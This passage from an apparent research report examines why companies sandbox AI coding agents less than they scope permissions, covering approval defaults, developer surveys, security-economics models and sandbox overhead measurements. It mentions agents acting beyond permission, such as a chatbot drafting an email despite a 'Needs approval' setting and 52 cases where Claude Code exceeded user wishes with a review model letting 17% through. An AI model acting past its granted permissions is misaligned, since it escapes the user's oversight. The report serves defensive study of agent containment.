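Claude Code's defaults are the most instructive in the table because they depend on who runs the machine. In the cloud, Anthropic controls the environment and gives each session a virtual machine, limits its network connections to a default list, and keeps the user's GitHub token outside the machine. On a developer's own computer, all isolation is optional. Compatibility is a problem there, as it is for Nanobot, because the built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer. The sandbox also covers only commands, so the agent's file-editing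 tools and any connected tool servers still run directly on the computer. Suppliers seem most willing to isolate agents by default when they know exactly what machine the agent will run on.

An agent's sandbox may not run even when it is switched on. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported. This default is understandable, since the agent would otherwise stop working. But a company could enable the sandbox for all its staff and report in good faith that it isolates its coding agents, even though some of them run without the sandbox.

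An organization can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox through centrally managed settings, but it has less control over stronger forms of isolation. A team can put a container configuration in its code repository, but Anthropic calls this a convention because Claude Code will also run outside the container. To prevent that, the company needs separate device-management software. Developers would notice the restriction immediately, while an attack it prevented might go unnoticed.

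### Approval settings and how people use them

Builders treat approval differently from isolation. Nearly all the agents that Dai and colleagues reviewed had some approval or authorization control, and commercial products usually have approval on by default. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined the permission settings of five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes.

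The products differed in when they asked users for approval. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. Codex asked by default, but users could let an AI reviewer decide instead. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", apparently because an AI check had judged that the user's request implied permission. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

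Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 systems, most of them from research papers, that let users set permissions. Only three relied on the user to judge individual actions as they came up. Most of the others either tried to spare users this work, for example by predicting suitable permissions from the task, or enforced fixed rules automatically. The researchers worry that frequent prompts tire people, who then grant more permissions than they should.

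Developers' answers suggest that this happens. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed survey responses from 203 users of coding agents, collected in August and September 2026, after discarding almost two thirds of the submissions as rushed, duplicated or otherwise unreliable. Of these users, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, 53% restricted the agent's access, and 20% logged or audited its actions. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, including 21% who did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

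Reviewing code carefully made little difference to how closely developers checked their agents' actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). Heavy users might be more likely both to hear of incidents and to stop reading prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

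Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated with other safeguards. More autonomy was associated with more approvals without close review, but not with greater use of any safeguard, so people apparently do not add protections such as a sandbox to make up for their own inattention.

Part of the problem is that the prompts are hard to judge. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that someone answering a coding agent's prompt has to work out both what a command would do and whether it belongs to the task. Earlier studies of Android permission requests found that users paid limited attention even to those simpler questions.

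These are developers' own accounts of their habits, and they do not measure how many people turn approval off altogether. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had probably switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. This can be sensible for a reversible edit to a file, but not for a command that sends a password to a stranger.

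Anthropic has since changed the default. According to its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Claude Code could at first only read files by default and asked before making changes. Anthropic says that in current versions, sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code normally start in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Developers can return to manual approval, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organization. Accounts with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual approval.

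Users have to deliberately choose to skip almost all the checks, either by starting Claude Code with an option such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or by selecting the mode in personal or centrally managed settings. Selecting it in a project's own settings files has no effect, so a downloaded project can't remove the checks that way. Anthropic tells users who skip permissions to always run the agent in a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. For auto mode, it describes isolation as a useful extra.

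In about a year, Anthropic has replaced human approval as the default and left isolation optional on developers' computers. Approval prompts interrupt every user many times a day, which gives a supplier a strong reason to find a substitute, while the lack of a sandbox interrupts nobody. The change also affects how to read survey answers. A company using Claude Code's current defaults could say that something approves its agents' actions, but in most cases this would no longer be a person.

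### Why companies report less isolation than the code contains

About 70% of the agents that can run commands contain some form of sandbox, while only 24% of the companies in VentureBeat's two survey waves isolated their riskiest agents. Much of this difference may come from definitions, because a manager asked about sandboxes probably thinks of containers and virtual machines, not of a restricted mode. If so, it is fairer to compare the companies with the 38% of Wei's projects that used containers or WebAssembly. That share is 14 points higher than the companies' figure, but even if both samples were random, the difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

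The samples are also very different. The projects Dai and colleagues studied lean towards coding and browser agents, and 94% of them can run commands. Many of the "agents" in VentureBeat's surveys were closer to chatbots, which need a sandbox less. The code studies count every project once, however many people use it. OpenClaw, which has over 360,000 stars and runs its main session unsandboxed by default, counts the same as a project with 100 stars. A count of installations might therefore show less isolation than a count of projects.

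Features that are switched off by default very likely explain some of what remains. All four agents in Pirch and colleagues' study had some kind of sandbox in their code, but two left it off by default. If half the sandboxes that Dai and colleagues found were also off by default, about 35% of command-running agents would be isolated when installed, though four agents are far too few to establish that share. Still, Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default on developers' computers, and the people most likely to change the setting are busy with the work they installed the agent to do. Suppliers could largely settle the question by publishing the share of sessions that run in a sandbox.

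Companies do not seem to neglect permissions, even if they leave other safeguards switched off. Permission policies appear in 66% of command-running agents, and 65% of companies in VentureBeat's later wave reported enforcing permissions, though the definition was loose. This is probably because a company can scope permissions through its own identity system, whatever the agent's developers decided.

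Companies can also add isolation from outside. Anthropic says that organizations that already have containers most commonly run Claude Code in one of their own. But the company must then do the work of fitting the container to the agent. So when an agent ships with its safeguards off, a company can easily replace the missing permission rules, but replacing the missing sandbox takes a lot of work.

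## Economic theories of why one safeguard is bought and another is not

When an agent ships without a working sandbox, a company can still add one if it is willing to pay for the work. An economist would expect the company to compare that cost with the harm the sandbox prevents, and to adopt any safeguard for which

b × r × L > F + c × n

L is the loss that the company's agents will cause in an average year, counting harm to everyone, and r is the share of that loss the safeguard would remove. b is the part of the loss that the company itself bears. F is the integration cost per year (the one-time work spread over the safeguard's life), c is the running cost per task, and n is the number of tasks a year.

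### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A company's agents complete 200,000 tasks a year and cause an expected loss of $1,000,000. The company bears 60% of this loss, and its customers and other outsiders bear the rest.

Permission scoping would remove 30% of the loss, which saves the company $180,000 (0.6 × 0.3 × $1,000,000). It costs $30,000 a year for integration plus 10 cents per task, or $50,000 in total, so the company can easily justify buying it.

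Isolation would remove 60% of the loss, twice as much as scoping. It costs $150,000 for integration and $1 per task, or $350,000 in total. If the company has no other safeguard, isolation saves it $360,000 and is barely worth buying. But if scoping has already removed 30% of the loss, isolation can only reduce the remaining $700,000. It would then save the company only $252,000, so the company turns it down. Using isolation would still prevent $420,000 of harm to society, more than it costs.

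| Situation | Isolation saves the company | Isolation costs | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other safeguard | $360,000 | $350,000 | Barely |
| Scoping in place | $252,000 | $350,000 | No |
| Scoping in place, and the company bears the whole loss | $420,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| Scoping in place, and reusing an existing container platform cuts integration to $30,000 | $252,000 | $230,000 | Yes |
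| Scoping in place, and the running cost halves to $0.50 per task | $252,000 | $250,000 | Barely |

Two companies with the same risks and prices can end up with different safeguards because they bought a different one first. A company that isolated its agents first would still find scoping worthwhile, since scoping would save $72,000 and cost $50,000. It would also keep isolation, because once the integration work is paid for, dropping isolation would save only the $200,000 of running costs and would add $252,000 to the company's losses. Most companies start with scoping because they already have an identity system.

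In the 2012 lecture slides *Managing Security Investment Part III*, Moore makes the general point that a rational defender first buys the measures with the best ratio of benefit to cost, which leaves less loss for later measures to prevent. Moore notes that researchers had not yet confirmed this with data.

The example depends heavily on how much the two safeguards overlap. It assumes that isolation removes 60% of whatever loss scoping leaves. If they prevented entirely different losses, isolation would still save $360,000 after scoping, and the company would buy both. If isolation would have prevented every loss that scoping prevents, it would save only another $180,000. Isolation may also make scoping work better, because planted code that finds a saved password can get around the limits of the agent's role.

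Whether isolation is worth buying also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the loss is $5 per task. After scoping, isolation saves the company $1.26 per task and costs $1 per task plus the fixed $150,000, so it pays for itself above about 577,000 tasks a year. Large companies should therefore isolate more often than small ones, but in VentureBeat's June survey they seemed to do so less often. Either their integration costs grow too, perhaps because they have more systems to connect, or something besides cost is holding them back.

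### Losses that fall on others

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argues that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. One of his examples is cash machine fraud. When a customer in the US disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and it was almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks had much less.

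The European banks spent more on security than the US banks, but less effectively. So a company that bears little of the loss may still spend a lot. It may buy safeguards to satisfy an auditor and never check whether they work, which would appear in surveys as nominal adoption.

In the worked example, scoping pays for itself if the company bears at least 17% of the loss, but adding isolation pays for itself only if the company bears at least 83%. Therefore, as the company's share of the loss (b) falls, isolation, the more expensive safeguard, stops being worth buying well before scoping does.

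The company may also bear a smaller share of the loss from harms that isolation prevents. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computers, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Tight permissions would help prevent an agent from paying the wrong supplier, which costs its own company money. A sandbox with network rules would help stop planted code from using the agent to attack other websites, which mostly harms their owners. The company also bears a smaller share of the worst harms, because a company worth $50 million cannot lose $500 million.

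Even a company that bears all its own losses may not buy a safeguard because other companies haven't. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies two airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Each airline can screen the bags it checks in, but has no time to screen bags that arrive from the other. In the paper's numerical example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of a bomb in its own bags and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline.

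Screening costs an airline 185. It saves the airline 200 if its partner also screens, but only 180 if the partner does not, because a bomb transferred from the partner may still destroy the plane. So either both airlines screen or neither does. If neither does, each expects to lose 280, although both could have been safe by paying 185 each.

The problem is worse on computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities, protecting one machine in a network of ten is worth 200 if the other nine are protected and about 77 if they are not. As the network grows, the value of protecting one machine while the others are unprotected falls towards zero.

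AI agents can have this problem too. In most of the companies VentureBeat surveyed, at least some agents share credentials. If two agents share a credential, isolating one of them does not stop an attacker from stealing it from the other. When separate teams decide about their own agents, each team therefore has less reason to isolate its agents if the other teams don't isolate theirs. Some companies would then probably isolate nearly all their agents, and others almost none.

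Interdependence also reduces the value of scoping, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. Like a low b, it matters more for the safeguard with the smaller margin. If the risk from others reduced the value of each safeguard in the worked example by 10%, scoping would still save $162,000 at a cost of $50,000, but isolation would cost more than it saved, even on its own.

Kunreuther and Heal consider several remedies. An airline liable for damage from its transferred bags would be willing to pay up to 300 for screening. But finding out whose bag caused an explosion is slow and expensive, and many companies would have similar trouble proving which agent caused a loss. An industry association could instead require all its members to protect themselves. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show that a campaign need not persuade everyone, because once a critical group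 invests, the others have reason to follow. The smallest such group is also the cheapest to persuade. For AI agents, a few large suppliers could perhaps form this group by changing their defaults.

Other kinds of connection give companies a reason to free-ride. In a thesis on cybersecurity investment by two connected firms, Lentso (2025) finds that when the effects of their spending add together, each tends to spend too little because it benefits from the other's spending. The problem remains even when the firms can learn from experience. If the effects of isolating agents added together in this way, a company would have less reason to isolate its own when its partners did, the opposite of the airline case.

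### Fixed costs and the 37% bound

The decision rule treats a safeguard as something a company either buys or does not buy. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, let a company spend any amount, z. They write v for the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more, and S(z, v) for the probability after it spends z. If A is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, the net benefit of spending z is

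[v − S(z, v)] × A − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

For example, let A be $400,000, let every attack succeed at first (v = 1), and let S, the probability of a breach after spending z dollars, be v / (0.00001z + 1). Spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach and saves $200,000. Another $100,000 would lower the probability only from a half to a third, saving about $67,000, so the company should stop at $100,000, which is 25% of its expected loss. If only a quarter of attacks would succeed at first, it should spend nothing more on security.

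Gordon and Loeb analysed two families of functions for S and proved that in both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one family, the company should spend nothing on protecting its most vulnerable information. With A again at $400,000 and the same productivity of spending, it should invest only if v is between about 10% and 70%. When a secret can leak in many ways, closing one hardly helps. A company whose agent must read and reply to strangers' messages might decide against a sandbox for this reason.

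Isolation in the worked example costs 58% of the $600,000 loss that the company bears. This is well over the bound, yet isolation is worth buying if no other safeguard is in place. This is possible because the bound applies when a company can buy protection in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb say that their result depends critically on the company already having some security infrastructure, such as access controls, so that new spending involves no new fixed costs. With a large enough fixed cost, the company would invest nothing. Their assumption fits a company that adds agents to its identity system, but not one that has to build an environment for them first.

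The bound can fail even without fixed costs. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, uses a function in which a certain budget, B, removes the risk completely:

S = v × (1 − z/B)^k, for z up to B

The best amount to spend can then come close to 50% of the expected loss. A small change to the function's tail keeps the function within Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. Without a technical requirement about smoothness, the amount can approach 100%. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accept that such exceptions exist and cite mathematicians who have extended the bound to many other functions.

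The bound holds, roughly, when each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Isolation may well violate this condition. A sandbox that closes nine of ten routes to the internet may stop few thieves, because the rest will use the tenth. Closing the tenth may then stop most of them. A company that capped its budget at 37% could therefore reject isolation that was worth buying.

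### What buyers and managers cannot see

In practice, a company may not be able to tell how much loss each safeguard removes, though the discussion so far has assumed it can. Anderson uses a standard example from the economist George Akerlof to explain what happens when it can't. Sellers offer 100 good used cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, and buyers cannot tell them apart. At first buyers offer the average value, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car for that, so only bad cars remain on the market, and the price falls to $1,000.

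If buyers cannot tell a sandbox that blocks outside connections from one that allows them, they will not pay extra for the better one, and suppliers will have little reason to build it. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes Anderson and Moore making this argument about security software in general.

The usual remedy is to have an expert test the product, but Anderson thinks this often goes wrong. The US government evaluated the products it relied on under its older Orange Book scheme, but under the later international scheme, Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one. Anderson also notes that managers often buy products they know to be mediocre from well-known suppliers to reduce their risk of being fired if something goes wrong. This could be one reason most of VentureBeat's respondents relied on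 their AI providers' security features, though convenience would explain it just as well.

The argument about used cars explains the gap poorly, however. If it were right, companies would buy cheap, weak versions of every safeguard. Reported isolation would then also be high, because a company with a weak sandbox can report isolation as easily as a company with loose roles can report scoping. The argument better explains why some of the isolation companies do have is weak. Buyers can also check some safeguards themselves, since an engineer can quickly test whether code in a container can reach an outside address.

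*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a related problem, in which workers have several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. For example, if a school pays teachers according to test scores, they might work harder on the basic skills in the test but spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

In their clearest result, a customer hires a building contractor and can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how the customer wants that effort divided. If the customer adds a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed. In the model, a fast job without any attention to detail is worthless to the customer, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor does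 not mind risk.

Managers may judge a product team by its launch date and a security team by how many AI agents have registered accounts. Neither measure gives anyone a reason to work on a sandbox, whose main benefit is that attacks fail. But a manager could count sandboxed agents as easily as registered accounts. It is hard to measure how tight a safeguard is, whether it is a role or a sandbox. The theory explains why loose safeguards are more common than strict ones, which fits the low rate of least privilege in the EMA survey. It does not explain why isolation lags behind scoping unless companies count accounts but not sandboxes. One could check this in security teams' reports to their managers.

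The result also requires the tasks to compete for the same effort. If doing one task makes another easier, rewarding the first helps both. This could be true of safeguards, because a team that lists the systems an agent needs can use that list to set both the agent's permissions and its network rules.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing tasks between two workers should make one person responsible for each task. Isolating an agent usually violates this principle because several teams share the work. The product team takes the blame if the sandbox delays the launch, but if the agent escapes, each team can blame another.

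### Fit with existing habits

Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, explains adoption partly by how well a new practice fits people's values, beliefs and past experience. In one of his cases, a health worker spent two years trying to persuade 200 families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, but only 11 housewives started doing so. Local tradition linked boiled water with illness, so most healthy villagers thought it was wrong for them to drink it. The British navy adopted citrus fruit against scurvy only in 1795, although a captain had shown in 1601 that lemon juice worked and a navy doctor had confirmed the benefit of citrus in 1747. Over the same period, the navy readily accepted new ships and guns.

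The encyclopedia entry *Diffusion and Adoption of Innovations* lists five features that affect how fast people adopt something new: its advantage over what it replaces, its compatibility with existing practice, its complexity, how easily people can try it, and how visible its results are. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, adds that preventive measures spread slowly, in part because their benefits come later. For someone who runs AI agents, the benefit of a safeguard may be that it prevents an attack they never hear about.

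Scoping and isolation are similar on most of these features. Both are preventive, a company can try either on a single agent, and neither has very visible results. Scoping does better on compatibility and complexity because security staff already know it from managing employees' accounts.

Compatibility can be made to explain either outcome, though. Most companies also use containers already, so if they had readily isolated their agents, one could have said that isolation was compatible with existing practice. To be useful, compatibility has to predict something that cost does not. The Peruvian case suggests a possible prediction. Boiling water took some fuel and time, but the main obstacle was a belief about who should drink boiled water. If companies resist isolation for a similar reason, such as staff thinking of agent security as a matter of accounts, many will go without it even when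 it is cheap and easy to switch on.

### Five explanations of the gap

Together, the theories, surveys and code studies suggest five compatible explanations for why companies report using isolation so much less than scoping.

| Explanation | What one should find if it is important |
|---|---|
| Isolation costs more and fits existing tools less well | Companies isolate more when they have a suitable platform or the supplier provides one, and when running costs fall; strict scoping, which also takes new work, is rare too |
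| Nobody clearly owns isolation | Companies isolate more after giving one team responsibility, even if the cost stays the same; safeguards that need several teams lag behind those that need one |
| Companies misjudge the threat | Companies isolate more after a serious incident or a convincing test, even if the cost stays the same |
| Many agents do not need isolation | The gap is small among companies whose agents run code or open untrusted files |
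| The survey questions create the gap | The gap shrinks when surveys define both safeguards equally strictly, or when someone inspects the systems |

Cost and fit are the best-supported explanation so far. Strict scoping seems to be rare, and Anthropic isolates Claude Code by default only on machines that Anthropic itself runs. The main evidence against this explanation is that large companies reported less isolation in June. Measuring what the safeguards cost would test it more directly.

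Unclear ownership would explain why a company with containers and engineers still fails to isolate its agents. It also fits the abandoned pilots in the EMA survey that kept their access. But those pilots' accounts were in identity systems, where ownership is supposed to be clear. If ownership is a problem there too, it may not explain much of the difference in adoption between isolation and scoping.

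Most companies probably do not underestimate L, the loss their agents may cause, since nearly all the leaders in the Arkose survey expected a serious incident. They could more easily be wrong about r, the share of that loss that scoping removes. In the worked example, suppose a company believes that scoping removes 60% of the loss when it really removes 30%. It would expect isolation to save $144,000 instead of $252,000, and would reject it at a cost of $200,000 even though it would save more than that. This mistake is plausible because EMA's respondents were confident in their access controls. Better information does not always lead to more care, however, as developers who had heard of incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely.

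Part of the answer is surely that many agents do not need isolation. Many of the "agents" in VentureBeat's surveys were little more than chatbots, which have a small L in the rule. But VentureBeat asked about isolating the highest-risk agents, so a company with even one dangerous agent has a reason to isolate. The explanation therefore covers only companies without any dangerous agents, and the survey does not show how many there are.

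The gap shrinks by about two thirds if one counts only strict scoping, so the wording of the questions clearly accounts for some of it. Isolation that providers run without their customers' knowledge could explain the rest. Inspecting a sample of companies' systems would settle this better than another survey.

Some of the obvious tests cannot separate these explanations. If suppliers turned on a working sandbox by default and most companies kept it, this would fit the cost explanation, but the default would have spared companies both the integration work and the need to decide which team should do it. Adoption after an incident is also hard to interpret, because a company may learn about the threat, find money for a sandbox and appoint someone to run it in the same month. The most informative cases would be companies where only one of these things changed, such as one that made a single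 team responsible for isolation while its tools and budget stayed the same.

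## What isolation and permission scoping cost: measurements

Companies isolate agents less often than they scope permissions, and the best-supported explanation is the burden of isolation, which can mean delay, computing bills or staff time. Measurements from 2026 suggest that a well-prepared sandbox adds very little delay to an agent's work. Staff time is probably the largest burden, and researchers have measured it least.

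### Start-up time

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the isolated environment an agent runs code in takes about 300 milliseconds to start with a Docker container, 200 with gVisor and 100 with Firecracker. gVisor places a substitute for the operating system's core between a container and the real core. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds, a figure that comes from a 2020 paper on Firecracker.

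Sandlock restricts a single process instead of building a whole environment, and it starts in about 6 milliseconds. Wang's company develops Sandlock. The two researchers timed only Sandlock and Docker side by side. They recommend using a microVM when customers who might attack one another share a machine.

All these times assume that the software is already on the machine. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the time for a container when the machine first had to download its image, the set of files it starts from. With three common Python packages in the image, the container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages.

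A company can avoid most of this wait by keeping a snapshot, a saved copy of a container's memory with the packages already loaded. Restoring a snapshot took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, while loading the same packages normally took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds, even from precompiled files. Normal loading would presumably take about as long without a container, so a sandbox with the right snapshot can be ready sooner than an ordinary program that loads the same packages.

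But someone has to predict which packages the agent will need. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent called for new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step only after seeing the result of the previous one.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured far longer delays. They ran Claude Code in containers on 144 software engineering tasks, which took 6 to 11 minutes on average depending on the model. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, or at least a minute and a half, even though the images were already on the machine. Podman, the container software, spent most of this time reassigning ownership of the files in the image. This takes longer for larger images, and the ones in the study averaged 3.5 GB.

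| Environment | Time until ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around a single process | 0.006 s | Wang and Zheng |
| Firecracker microVM | 0.1 s | Wang and Zheng |
| gVisor | 0.2 s | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker container | 0.3 s | Wang and Zheng |
| Container restored from a snapshot | 0.3–0.4 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |
| Container with an image to download | 17 s | Sivaraman and colleagues |
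| Podman container with a large image, plus the agent | Over 90 s | Zheng and colleagues |

Startup time thus depends much less on the type of isolation than on how well someone has prepared it. A microVM, the strongest option in the table, is among the fastest to start, while an ordinary container can take more than a minute. A team that tries isolation once, with a large image and default settings, could reasonably conclude that isolation is slow.

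### Slower tools

Once the environment is running, the slowdown depends on the type of work. In Wang and Zheng's test, the Redis database handled 24% fewer requests per second in Docker than without it, with 50 clients sending requests at once. *Nexus* (2026) reports a smaller effect for a simple data service. With payloads of up to 64 KB, the container typically added less than a millisecond (3% to 11%) to each request.

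*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, puts gVisor's overhead at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% more time for sequential file reads. The connection delay hardly matters to an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from its model.

None of these tests closely resembles what coding agents do. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, test suites took up 45% to 73% of the time agents spent on shell commands. Every run took place in a container, so there is no unisolated run to compare. But tools took up only 20% to 35% of the time after the agent started, so even a sandbox that made every tool 40% slower would increase the total time after startup by only 8% to 14%.

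### Memory and the computing bill

Stronger isolation uses more memory. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One machine there holds up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs. Some of the difference may come from the workloads, because DeepSeek recommends microVMs for security tasks and for agents that operate a desktop, which may need more memory anyway. Higher memory use was also the main drawback when web browsers began to isolate sites from one another.

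Agents' memory use is very uneven, so it is hard to reserve the right amount. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, Claude Code used about 185 MB most of the time, but a test suite could raise this to as much as 4 GB for a second or two. A company that reserves enough for the peak wastes over 90% of the memory. If it reserves only the average, the operating system may kill the agent mid-task, and the agent loses its work.

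In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how much sandboxes add to the cost of running agents. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and three OpenAI models. The sandbox's processor time and memory made up 16% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna. The model accounted for almost all the rest.

The sandbox's share of the bill grows as models get cheaper. The lowest price for a model above a fixed level of ability fell about 40-fold between models released in November 2025 and those released in July 2026, while Amazon's price for running containers stayed roughly the same. A manager looking at the bill could think isolation had become expensive, although its price had barely changed.

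These shares overstate the cost of isolation, because an agent needs a processor and memory to run its tests wherever it runs them. Most of the avoidable cost comes from idle time, since a typical sandbox keeps its resources reserved while the agent waits for the model. Li and colleagues built a system that lends out these idle resources, and it completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks on the same machines. If the sandbox bill fell by a factor of 3.8, the share for GPT-6.1 Sol would drop from 34% to about 12%. A large provider can do this kind of scheduling, but a company with only a few agents has few idle resources to share among them.

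### A 320-second task

Suppose a task has 40 steps, each with 6 seconds of model time and 2 seconds of tool time. It takes 320 seconds, close to the shorter of the two averages that Zheng and colleagues measured. If isolation adds 1 second at the start and makes tools 10% slower, which adds another 8 seconds, the total delay is 9 seconds, or just under 3%.

Suppose that isolation blocks something the agent needs in 5% of tasks, such as a connection to a website missing from the permitted list. If a person takes 15 minutes to resolve each case, the average is 45 seconds of staff time per task, five times the delay.

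| Assumption changed | Delay per task | Staff time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 s | 45 s |
| A new container for every step, at 0.3 s each | 20 s | 45 s |
| The machine must download the image | 25 s | 45 s |
| Tools run 40% slower | 33 s | 45 s |
| Start-up takes 100 s | 108 s | 45 s |
| Isolation blocks 1% of tasks | 9 s | 9 s |

If isolation blocks at least one task in a hundred, the delay is longer than the staff time only with the very slow start. Staff time is also more expensive. Nobody may notice if an agent takes 9 seconds longer overnight, but 45 seconds of an engineer's time costs 75 cents at $60 an hour.

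In the earlier worked example, a company that already scoped permissions would buy isolation only if its running cost were below about 51 cents per task. If isolation blocked 5% of tasks, the blocked work alone would cost 75 cents per task, which is over that limit. If it blocked 3%, the blocked work would cost 45 cents, and the company might buy it. The decision could therefore depend on a difference of two percentage points in a rate companies rarely measure.

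The delay caused by a block also depends on who deals with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the AI reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, a task with 40 calls would have about a 15% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent. But the agent receives the reason for each refusal and usually finds another way, so a block typically adds one more attempt, or 8 seconds in the example. A person steps in only after repeated refusals.

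When a sandbox blocks a request, the agent may see only a failed connection, which looks the same as a website that is down. Clearer error messages could therefore help a company more than a faster sandbox would, at least where the agent has a permitted alternative.

### What sandbox users find difficult

Users' complaints fit this picture. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed users of coding agents before building a sandbox meant to be easier to use. Among the 33 who used a sandbox or had used one, only 4 complained that it was slow. Setting everything up from scratch was a problem for 8, networking for another 8, and sharing files with the rest of the computer for 7. (Respondents could choose several answers.)

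Some of these problems come from small design decisions. Prasakis tested five Mac sandboxes, including SideKernel, and three required the user to list any network ports before starting the sandbox. A developer who later found that the agent's test website needed another port would have to restart the sandbox.

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. But 6 of the 7 people who had given up their sandbox said the security benefit was not worth the effort. They had presumably got past the initial setup, so they must have quit because of the continuing work or because they thought the danger was low.

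The 35 people who had never used a sandbox gave different reasons. Most (21) had never considered using one, 11 did not know of a good option, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Delay and setup work cannot have deterred the people who had never considered it. This is some evidence that companies and developers also neglect isolation out of habit or because they misjudge the threat.

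The survey is small and informal, and Prasakis describes its results as anecdotal. The respondents came from the author's professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of them worked in security. They were also describing their own computers. In a company, a platform team can solve the setup problem once for hundreds of developers, but the solution has to work for all of them.

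### Fewer approval requests

Isolation can also save staff time. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's original permission requests. After Anthropic added a sandbox in which the agent could run most commands without asking, permission requests fell by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

If the 320-second task would normally produce ten approval requests, removing 84% of them avoids 8.4 interruptions. That makes up for the 45 seconds of blocked work if each interruption takes more than about 5 seconds. Reading a shell command properly probably takes longer than that, but clicking "approve" out of habit takes only a second or two. The sandbox therefore saves the most time for careful users and very little for careless users, who need its protection more.

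An agent that works unattended has few approval requests to remove. The retailer's support agent would gain almost nothing from removing them, since it asks for approval only for large refunds.

Claude Code's auto mode also removes permission requests, without a sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Auto mode is less reliable than a boundary that the operating system enforces. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, the model that reviews actions in auto mode let 17% of them through. But a developer who only wants fewer interruptions now has an easier option than a sandbox, which weakens one of the best arguments for isolation.

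### The cost of narrow permissions

Permission scoping can block legitimate work too. The most detailed measurements come from Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), whose system *AgentBound* restricts tool servers. These programs give agents access to files, websites or databases through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and usually run with all the rights of the user who starts them.

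Under AgentBound, each server comes with a list of the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. AgentBound bases its vocabulary for these capabilities on Android's app permissions. When the server starts, the user narrows each capability to particular folders or web addresses, and a container blocks everything else. Because AgentBound uses isolation to enforce permissions, its measurements apply to both.

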